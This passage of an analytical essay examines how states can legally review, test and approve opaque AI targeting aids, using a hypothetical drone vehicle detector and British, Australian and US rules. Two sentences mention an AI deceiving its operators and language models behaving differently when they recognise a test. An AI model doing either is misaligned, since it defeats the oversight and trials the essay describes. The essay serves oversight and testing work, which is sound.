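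Good test results may not be enough if a system could be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. If the detector did well in trials only because the military vehicles stood near trees, it would endanger farmers whose tractors were near trees. Buchan worries that without a technical explanation, a system's good record may be "more luck than judgement". A wrong reason matters legally because it makes future behaviour harder to foresee. Testers can reduce the problem without knowing the system's reasons, by trying tractors near trees and tanks in the open, but they cannot test for a wrong reason that nobody has thought of.

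The problem grows when one system's output becomes another's input. A contractor might connect the detector to a second model that ranks targets and a third that proposes weapons. Boothby asks whether such a combination may be impossible to explain as a whole, and Kwik and Van Engers write that it may, even if people can interpret each model separately. Suppose the ranking model treats scores of 0.91 and 0.99 alike and passes on only a rank. The commander then sees "priority 2" and can't tell that the detector gave this vehicle a lower score than others. Lawyers who cleared each model separately would miss this, so they need to examine the combination the unit will use.

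Boothby also asks whether people can trust what they cannot explain, and expects states to answer that trust is a matter of degree. The level of trust they require would depend on what a system does and what happens if it fails. On a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. National policy would set the threshold for each class of system, and testers would measure systems against it.

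This would be fairer to developers and commanders than leaving each reviewer to decide how much trust is enough. But it works only if somebody can measure trustworthiness, and Boothby leaves open whether anyone can. National policy also cannot override the treaty. A ministry might set its threshold at six and buy a weapon that scores seven, but attacks with that weapon are still indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective.

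Boothby then considers whether states may use autonomous systems only if they can explain them. Parts of such systems already search for and identify targets, and Boothby expects a state fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. This forecast is plausible, but it is not a reason to think that using the technology would be lawful.

Boothby considers commanders entitled to assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set out in the weapons review and the instructions for use. This assumption is sensible for matters that a commander in the field cannot check, such as the training data, but it covers the system and not each attack. Article 57 applies to whoever plans or decides on an attack, so a commander who can see a tractor on the screen cannot justify striking it by citing the ministry's approval of the system.

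Fighter pilots already rely heavily on others. In a case Jensen takes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, a pilot who cannot see the target through bad weather relies on the aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance system and the staff who vetted the target. Jensen notes that such attacks happen all the time, and that responsibility for them extends to the people who planned, approved and equipped them. The pilot's trust is reasonable only if those people did their work, which includes reviewing the weapon.

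### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Many states probably neglect this duty. Fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct these reviews, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can seldom judge how rigorous they are.

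The treaty lets each state choose who conducts the review. It could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that people on the battlefield would have the expertise to review complex AI. The reviewer must understand how the developer trained the system and what the test results mean, and will usually need help from engineers.

The duty to review a new weapon begins when the state starts to study it and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. The review can be light at first and more thorough during development. A ministry that buys a finished system has to conduct its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval.

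The reviewer checks the system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, against all the international law that binds the state. For a system that watches a city, this may include human rights law on privacy. Cost, efficiency and ethics fall outside the review. Buchan's sequence of steps might work out like this for the vehicle detector:

| Step | Result for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
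| Does Article 36 apply? | Yes, on Buchan's reading, because the output helps the army choose targets |
| Does a specific rule ban or restrict the system? | No treaty bans vehicle-detection software |
| Would normal use break a general rule, such as distinction? | Not if a person verifies each target. A strike on the score alone could |
| What conditions would keep its use lawful? | Only the tested model version, only in terrain like that of the trials, and a second look at anything that might be farm machinery |

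A reviewer can still examine much about an opaque system. The company can hand over its training records and the system's results in different weather and terrain, and the ministry's assessors have already recorded what they could not explain. Boothby would also have the reviewer check that the tests set the same tasks as the unit will, and used the same kinds, sources and quantities of data. Testers should also establish whether the system reliably warns its operator when bias, hacking, corrupted software or deception by the AI itself stops it from working as designed.

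Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail, but this is probably impossible. Kwik and Van Engers quote researchers who concluded that nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail when the task is complex. A reviewer can still ask for the list the testers used and approve the system only for the conditions they covered.

Buchan says technical experts must convince the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. In one of Buchan's examples, an armed robotic vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders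 without knowing what causes the difference. If no workable condition would make the use lawful, the state cannot field the system.

### Updates and new uses

An existing system needs a new review when it undergoes what Buchan calls a material change. Converting software that guards a state's own networks into software that pursues attackers on their networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A system also needs a new review when the state's legal obligations change. Boothby adds that further legal advice is necessary when the intended circumstances of use change. Moving the detector from farmland to a desert would therefore require further legal advice, even if the company had not changed the model's weights.

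Retraining is harder to classify, because nobody can tell its effect from the new weights. The company may describe an update as minor and be wrong. Australia's guidance extends legal reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life, while Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. For an opaque model, these positions may differ little in practice, because the ministry has to test each update to find out whether the change was material. The ministry could agree on a set of trials in advance and send the model back for legal review if the results changed by more than a stated amount.

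This arrangement would not work for a system that keeps learning in the field, since its behaviour could change between missions. Kwik and Van Engers suggest freezing the algorithm after development. This would make the system somewhat less versatile, but the unit would at least be using the model that the lawyers had reviewed.

### Why decision-support systems may escape review

Public debate has focused on autonomous weapons. According to an ICRC blog post (2022), decision aids and other unarmed technologies are often overlooked and lack a suitable forum. The ICRC does not classify decision-support systems as autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether anyone has to review them.

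Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and the treaty defines neither term. Buchan uses a common definition of means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this reading, software that processes information for targeting needs a review, unlike software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Lavender and the Gospel would both need one, even though people make the final decisions.

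The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could field a similar tool without a weapons review. Even a state that accepts the wider definition might miss the vehicle detector, because the contractor sells it as part of a mapping product, and an official who read only the purchase order could reasonably conclude that mapping software needs no review. If the army later built the same detector into a missile, the Netherlands and Switzerland would examine it as part of the missile. A ministry can avoid missing such tools by requiring a legal review of any software whose output helps people choose what to attack, whatever the contract calls it.

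## Using tests as evidence in place of explanations

The lawyers who reviewed the vehicle detector had no explanations to examine, so most of the conditions they set depended on trial results. The British government has made it official policy to use test results in place of explanations. In paragraph 60 of its AI directive, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence concedes that people may be unable to explain an individual decision but argues that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing can establish the overall level of risk, and officials can then judge whether a system is safe enough and whether its benefits justify the risk.

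Testing replaces a question about one output with a question about many. A trial with 500 tractors can show how often the detector marks tractors, and a ministry can decide whether that rate is tolerable without knowing the cause. No trial will reveal why the tractor scored 0.91. If the army had struck it, the driver's family would want to know what went wrong that afternoon, and they could not learn that from the rate.

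The ministry does not expect testing to provide enough evidence for every system. Software engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but the directive acknowledges that machine learning often prevents this. If that leaves too much doubt about the evidence for a particular use, staff must not adopt AI for it. The cover note also describes many of the directive's requirements as an "ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing the supporting tools in 2024. British projects may therefore fall some way short of the test programme the directive describes.

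### Building the case

Testers first write down the operational design domain. For the vehicle detector, this might be farmland in daylight between April and October, filmed by one type of camera from 1,000 to 3,000 metres. The ministry requires projects to share this description with operators and the officials who own the risk. It also wants projects to limit where, when or for what purpose a system may be used, since these limits make the risk easier to measure. If the company built its model for civilian use, the project must identify how military conditions differ and test for any loss of performance.

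The project then sets performance targets for that domain. The detector might have to find at least 90% of military vehicles and mark no more than 3% of other objects and fewer than 1% of ambulances. The directive requires testers to have more confidence where a failure would cause more harm, so they need the strongest evidence that the detector meets the ambulance target.

It can be hard to tell whether a system has failed a test. The mistake is obvious when a target detection system draws a box around a tractor, but some errors are subtler. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a US Air Force experiment in which AI wrote battle plans quickly but made subtle errors, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. Scorers without the right expertise might have passed those plans.

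The company needs one set of footage to train the model and another to decide when it has trained enough. A separate team needs a third set to check the finished model, and ideally films its own. The directive calls for data that is relevant to the intended conditions, covers their full range, represents rare objects adequately and is accurately labelled. If the company splits one batch of video at random, nearly identical frames may land in different sets, and the team will be checking the model on scenes the model has practically memorised. The model may also respond differently to artificial footage than to real footage, even if both look realistic to the testers, because it may rely on features that a person would not notice.

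Next, the checking team tries to make the detector fail. The directive requires tests at the edges of the domain and evidence of safe behaviour outside it. The team could try dusk, rain on the lens, half-hidden trucks and tractors towing pipes. It could then try snow, where safe behaviour might mean showing a warning and no longer drawing boxes. Another group, playing the enemy, could add netting and decoys.

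The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for American government testers, says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can greatly change the output. Average results can therefore look good while the worst ones are very bad. Developers can train a model to improve its worst results, but this usually makes its average results somewhat worse. When the government cannot run the model separately from the product around it, its testers have to look for these weaknesses from outside, for example through simulation.

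Field trials test the complete system with real operators. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to analyse any difference between the test environment and the operational one, including different sensors or computer hardware. A detector that did well on stored video may do worse on video that a drone has compressed to send over a weak radio link.

### Comparison with people

The ministry allows projects to use a standard called "globally at least equivalent", or GALE, when an AI system replaces or assists an existing method and the existing performance targets are still acceptable. For instance, a program that plans vehicle routes should carry no greater risk of failure than the people who planned them before. This rule is sensible because, without it, a ministry might reject a detector that makes five mistakes and keep a team of analysts who make ten.

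Comparing a system with people requires measuring how well the people do. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven did not match the analysts' accuracy, though it may have improved since, and the figures do not measure speed. Boothby notes in the Lieber Institute article that people probably make more mistakes as the pace of war increases, so a baseline taken from unhurried analysts could overstate how accurate people are at that pace.

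A detector can have the same overall error rate as human analysts and still be likely to do more harm. Suppose that both wrongly mark 2% of civilian vehicles, but the analysts' mistakes are mostly empty lorries while many of the detector's are ambulances. The number of mistakes can also grow while the rate stays the same, since a detector that lets the army examine ten times as many vehicles will make ten times as many errors. A project team would do better to compare each serious kind of error separately, in expected numbers as well as rates, than to read the word "globally" as permission to average out these differences.

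### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the testers show the detector *n* ambulances and it marks none of them. The true rate of wrong marks, *p*, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance that the detector leaves any one ambulance unmarked is 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent, the chance that it leaves all *n* unmarked is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The testers want the highest failure rate *p* that could still plausibly have produced no failures in *n* tests. By convention, they set the probability of that result at 5% and solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

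| Ambulances shown, none marked | 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong marks |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

A detector that wrongly marks one ambulance in 11 could still pass 30 trials without an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, and even that rate may not be low enough. If the army's drones film 2,000 ambulances during a campaign, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 20 wrong marks, and an operator would have to catch every one. Showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

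Even a good detector can fail a trial that allows no errors. One that wrongly marks 0.5% of ambulances, half the permitted rate, would mark at least one of 299 ambulances in 78% of trials. The testers could instead plan a larger trial that allows one error, since one wrong mark in 473 ambulances is also enough to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. They must choose the rule in advance, because they can no longer claim 95% confidence if they start with 299 ambulances and keep adding more after each failure until the figures look acceptable.

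The formula assumes independent trials, which is easy to forget when testing with drone video. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 299 pictures of one ambulance in 12 seconds, but they amount to little more than a single trial. The testers need pictures of different ambulances in different places, from different angles and in different light. If the limit has to hold separately in clear weather, rain and dusk, they need 299 independent trials for each, or 897 in all. A determined ministry could probably film that many. If it needed 2,995 for each condition, it would probably have to rely on simulation and show that the detector responds to simulated ambulances as it does to real ones.

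### When most of the marks are wrong

An operator looking at a box drawn by the detector wants to know how likely it is to contain a military vehicle. That depends on how common military vehicles are in the area as well as on the detector.

Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. The detector draws boxes around 95% of the military vehicles and, wrongly, around 2% of the other 9,900 objects. That makes 95 correct boxes and 198 wrong ones, so only 32% of the boxes are right.

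Engineers call the 95% the detector's recall and the 32% its precision. A supplier might prefer to quote accuracy, the share of all 10,000 objects that the detector handled correctly, which is 98%. But a detector that never drew a box would be 99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 military vehicles. The Department of Defense makes the same point with a model that would be 99.99999% accurate but useless because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

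The detector's precision changes with the area, even if its recall and its rate of wrong marks stay the same:

| Military vehicles among 10,000 objects | Right marks | Wrong marks | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The last row resembles many test sets, because testers include extra examples of rare objects to have enough to measure. Even if 98% of a detector's marks were right in such a trial, nine in ten could be wrong over a quiet farming district. Testers should report recall and the rate of wrong marks, and let each unit work out the precision for its own area.

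The same effect changes the meaning of a score. Suppose engineers tested a system on footage in which half the objects were military vehicles, and found that 91% of the boxes scoring 0.91 were right. If only one object in 100 is a military vehicle, and nothing else changes, about 9% of the boxes with that score will be right. An operator who learned in training that 0.91 means a 91% chance would greatly overestimate how likely those boxes are to be right.

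The contractor can reduce wrong marks by having the detector draw boxes only at higher scores. At a stricter setting, the detector might wrongly mark 0.5% of other objects instead of 2%, but find only 80 of the 100 military vehicles instead of 95. About 62% of its marks would then be right. A unit searching for an ambush might prefer the original setting, while a unit choosing targets might prefer the stricter one. The Department of Defense warns against the common practice of combining recall and precision into a single figure that treats them as equally important, and wants testers to ask soldiers which errors matter more.

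The detector is still useful at a precision of 32%, because it reduces 10,000 objects to 293, few enough for a team to check, and those 293 include most of the military vehicles. These figures support using the detector to decide where people should look, but not to decide what to strike.

### Where test results stop applying

All of these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes what happened in 2021 when testers changed the conditions for an experimental American program. The program had performed well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25% of the time. Its confidence scores were still around 90%, so trusting only high scores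 would have given an operator little protection. The failure came to light in a test, as it should, but a narrower test would have missed it.

Maven's rate of correct identifications also fell, from about 60% overall to below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Military Times. Both cases show how far performance can fall when conditions change, but neither compares an acceptance trial with later results in combat. Armed forces seldom publish such comparisons.

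Extra testing in one place can even make a system perform worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a system trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it to improve its European results, it may get worse in the tropics, and no European trial will reveal this.

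An enemy can deliberately create conditions that differ from those in a trial. If a detector finds every military vehicle in the open but none under netting, and 5% of the vehicles in the trial are under netting, its recall (the share of vehicles it finds) will be 95%. If the enemy then covers all its vehicles, recall falls to zero. High statistical confidence in the trial result can't rule this out, because the enemy chooses the cases the detector faces. Tests in which people play the enemy are useful, but passing them shows only that the detector resisted the tricks those people tried.

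An average can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. Suppose a trial includes 900 military trucks, of which the detector finds 98%, and 100 air-defence vehicles, of which it finds 68%. The overall detection rate is 95%. A pilot who relied on that figure to plan a route would be in much more danger than they realised. Testers can report each subgroup separately, but only if they have thought to label it and have enough examples to measure it.

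Rare situations may never arise in a trial. One that occurs on one flight in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a trial of 1,000 flights. Testers can stage such a situation only if they have thought of it, so reports of near misses from soldiers and drone crews are a good source of test cases.

After an update, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and existing behaviour, because a network that learns something new may lose something it could do before. If the company adds footage of tractors to the training data to correct the original mistake, the old ambulance results no longer count as evidence about the new model. The testers need to include some ambulances the company has never seen, because if it has learned which of the original 299 caused trouble, it may have tuned the model to them.

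Errors also add up when the detector feeds the models that rank targets and propose weapons. If each of the three models is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 86% of the time. But the errors may well not be independent, because the later models depend on the detector's output, so testers cannot simply multiply the separate results. General-purpose models, such as language models, may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

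A record of 299 clean trials is still strong evidence about ambulances like those tested, in similar conditions, with the same version of the model. After the system is fielded, the ministry has to monitor whether those conditions continue to hold.

### Who runs the tests

A country that relies on tests in place of explanations needs people and places to carry them out. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, that realistic live testing of increasingly capable and interconnected systems is neither practical nor affordable within the UK. Satellites can observe the trials, British ranges cannot easily reproduce enemy jamming, and too little equipment is free for testing. The ministry wants to combine simulation and range tests with data from exercises and operations. This is reasonable, but some of the evidence for a system may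 then arrive only after soldiers have started using it. The ministry also expects that some systems may need updates within minutes or hours, which would leave no time to gather new test data, such as footage of hundreds of ambulances.

The United States has larger test ranges but has shrunk the independent office that oversees operational tests, which check how weapons perform in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields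 they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

According to audit figures quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), the testing office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The letter comes from critics who want the cuts reversed, and GAO notes that several factors contributed to the shorter list. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for developing weapons. Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

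The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Terrill also writes that the office has removed all its public reports from its website, so outsiders have less chance to check whether the remaining tests are adequate. The changes affect weapons of every kind, and the published totals do not show how many of the programmes use AI.

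The Pentagon's test policies also need improvement. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers and repeated tests during development. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

AI oversight is short of staff too. A January 2026 strategy directed the department to adopt AI faster, and by February officials had counted 378 uses across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. That same month, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

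## Approving the system and naming who is accountable

After the testers report, somebody has to decide whether their figures are good enough. In testing, the detector wrongly marked 2% of civilian objects, and whoever lets an army unit use it anyway may later have to defend that decision to a court or a parliamentary committee. This decision matters more than usual when the system is opaque, because nobody will be able to defend its individual outputs.

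Britain, Australia and the United States have published rules on who decides whether to approve a military AI system. The British and Australian rules cover the vehicle detector, but the main American rule probably does not.

### Britain

JSP 936, the directive that lets British officials rely on test results instead of explanations, also specifies who approves a system. The Ministry of Defence lists object detection in surveillance video among the uses the directive covers, so a contractor cannot avoid the rules by selling the detector as mapping software.

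A project starts with an ethical risk assessment. The team identifies everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of attacks, and rates the possible harms by severity and likelihood. The overall rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
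| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore need a minister's approval, even if its cost alone would not require it. If the risk is major or worse, the team should also record why it chose AI over an existing technology.

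Existing policy gives special attention to novel or contentious uses and to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force. The team must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy, if the ethical risk is high enough. JSP 936 does not settle whether software that only suggests targets counts as kinetic. A cautious team would assume that it does, because software that marks a tractor as a target can lead to a strike on it.

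The rating measures residual risk and assumes that the controls work as intended. If they don't, the decision to approve a dangerous system could go to an official who is too junior. Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects and the detector draws 198 wrong boxes. If operators catch 90% of them, about 20 reach the commander. If hurried operators catch only half, 99 do. A team that assumed a 90% catch rate might rate the risk as moderate, and the Army could then approve the detector itself. Had the team assumed 50%, the decision might have gone to a defence-wide committee. Field trials can measure how many wrong boxes operators catch, and the approving official should ask for that number before accepting the rating.

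Under JSP 936, a project cannot leave all responsibility with the operator. For every agreed use, the project must state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable, and it must review both if the use changes. It must also analyse how the work is split between people and software to make sure no gap in accountability remains.

Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. Each part's executive board sends the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. When a system moves from its developers to the Army, the outgoing senior officer must ensure that the Army has working accountability arrangements, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk.

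The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these officers' statements. Seventeen organisations had named an officer, including the Royal Navy and the ministry's own police force. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of qualified people. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage", which seems fair. Its report is good evidence that the posts exist, but it does not record how many systems officials approved, refused or referred to ministers.

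The report also says that the senior officers do not build, test or certify systems, and are not responsible for assuring or deploying any particular system. Yet under JSP 936 the incoming officer is expected to accept the risk of using the product, so that officer may depend entirely on other people to know what the risk is. Day to day, the project's senior responsible owner is more likely to answer for the detector, managing most risks locally and passing the serious ones upwards.

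### Australia

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) build the procedure around one person, the Accountable Officer. The role passes to a new official as the system moves through its life cycle. For the vehicle detector, the officer might first be the head of the purchasing project and then the capability manager who brings the software into service. The settings cover nearly all AI in Australian defence, from research to decommissioning, though the signals intelligence agency has its own framework.

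Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and tell the successor about them. That includes the control model, which describes how users interact with the system and how people keep control, for example by approving every action or by supervising and stepping in. The transfer itself must also be in writing. The detector's outgoing officer would have to write down and tell the successor that the trials covered only farmland in daylight, that nobody knows why the tractor scored 0.91, and that an operator must check every box, so the successor could not later claim ignorance.

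An Accountable Officer who hands over the role still answers for the decisions they made, as all officials do. An Accountable Officer who delegates a task also still answers for it. Suppose one officer accepts the ambulance trials in February, another takes over in May, and in August a strike on an object the detector had boxed hits an ambulance at dusk. A board of inquiry could ask the first officer why they considered 299 ambulances enough, and the second why a unit was using the detector outside daylight hours.

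The Australian rules also require AI to be "explainable", but in an unusual sense. The relationship between a system's inputs and outputs must be traceable, and people must be able to interact with the system meaningfully. This is easier than giving a true reason for an output. The detector could arguably pass, because a log can show which frame produced which score, and engineers have shown that the score falls from 0.91 to 0.30 when they hide the pipes. The rules do not specify how much tracing is enough, so an official in a hurry could accept the log alone. An investigator would then have an input and an output without knowing what connects them.

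The published settings also do not specify how senior an official must be to accept a given risk, as the British approval levels do. They require controls to be proportionate to the likely consequences. The detector would certainly have an Accountable Officer, but that officer might not be senior enough to refuse it.

### The United States

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. On a natural reading, it doesn't cover mapping software that displays video from an unarmed drone, even if the army then shells a target shown in that video.

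If the army put the detector on an armed drone and an operator still chose each target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous. The directive's general rules on design, testing and training would apply, but the drone would not need the senior review that autonomous weapon systems go through twice.

Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and accounts for the risk to non-targets. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. At this stage, test plans and a preliminary legal review are enough.

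Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that operators are trained, that the legal review is complete and that there is a system for monitoring changes in use. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This condition is hard to meet with an opaque model. The company might retrain the detector in days, but it could not identify the weights that had caused the fault, so only further trials would show whether the fault had gone.

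A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions cover:

- weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment
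- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of one of the reviewing officials. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

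According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office received the requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon. Outsiders also do not know how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the process.

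The directive calls for a weapon's technology and data to be auditable and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the consequences of failure. This requirement applies to the technology and data, not to individual outputs. An engineer might well satisfy it by describing how the company trained the detector and on what footage. The checks before fielding cover whether trained operators can readily understand the screens and controls, but they don't require a reason for each target the weapon selects, so an opaque weapon can pass.

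The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also not fully clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow such a group must be. The directive's glossary settles part of this by excluding general classes of target and even a particular model of tank. A missile sent to find any military vehicle in a valley would therefore be autonomous and need senior review.

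In a harder example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander has still chosen the targets. According to the article, the directive also has no obvious place for AI that proposes courses of action to a commander. The vehicle detector is similarly hard to place, since it influences a strike without being part of the weapon.

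### The order to revise the American rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing. It defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and does not mention explainability. Its passage on accountability keeps commanders and agency heads answerable for respecting civil liberties, including privacy and free speech, but does not address mistaken targets.

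A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). After such an incident, an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces, and an enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. In one of six questions, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The 2023 directive does not cover these systems when they are not part of a weapon.

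Gallego's concern about haste was reasonable, since the Pentagon had already cut the office that oversees its operational tests. Still, nobody outside the Pentagon had seen the changes he was objecting to, and a faster procedure is not always weaker.

The deadline was 3 September 2026. No public report of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore seems to be the latest public version.

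Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would write the existing review into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. With a neural network, the software can easily store the frame, the model version and the score, but nobody can record the logic, so Congress would need to specify what it would accept instead.

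The three procedures would treat the vehicle detector very differently:

| | Britain | Australia | United States (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover it? | Yes | Yes | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon |
| Who accepts the risk? | An official or committee whose level depends on the residual risk | The Accountable Officer, at no stated rank | Nobody under this directive |
| On what evidence? | A risk assessment, and tests that are stronger where failure would do more harm | Documented risks, limits and controls | None under this directive |
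| What must people be able to explain? | As much as each group needs to use the system responsibly | How inputs relate to outputs | For weapons, the technology and its data sources |

### A record for the vehicle detector

A ministry could combine the British approval levels with the Australian handover in a single accountability record. Each row would cover one decision and carry the owner's name, post and signature, the date and the model version. For the detector it might look like this, with posts in place of names:

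| Decision | Owner | Evidence accepted | Residual risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an opaque model | Senior responsible owner | It found 95 of 100 vehicles, and the best readable model found 70 | Nobody can explain a single box |
| Accept the training data | Project's chief engineer | A cleared inspector examined the footage | The footage had no tractors, so farm machinery may confuse the model |
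| Accept the test results | Head of the separate test team | No wrong marks on 299 ambulances, and wrong marks on 2% of other objects | The true rate for ambulances could be almost 1%. Netting and snow remain a danger |
| Approve the detector for service | Official at the level the risk rating requires | The results above, legal advice, and a trial of how many wrong boxes operators catch | Some wrong boxes will get past the operators |
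| Take it over from the project | Army capability manager | A signed statement of limits, and operators' training records | Units may be tempted to use it outside farmland and daylight |
| Install a retrained version | Army capability manager | New trials, including ambulances the company has never seen | The new version may have faults that the trials missed |
| Use it on a mission | Unit commander | The limits, and an estimate of how many boxes will be right in that area | In a quiet district, nine boxes in ten may be wrong |

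The table has an evidence column because a forum has to judge what each person knew when they signed. If the detector later marks an ambulance, the head of the test team can show that 299 clean trials met the agreed target. The board can then ask whoever set the target whether it was strict enough. The table has no row for the decision to set the target, but a real record would need one.

Operators are not listed as owners either. They are accountable for how they check each box, but they did not choose the model or accept its error rate. A record that listed only the operator and the commander would make it look as if the risk began with them.

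### How such records fail

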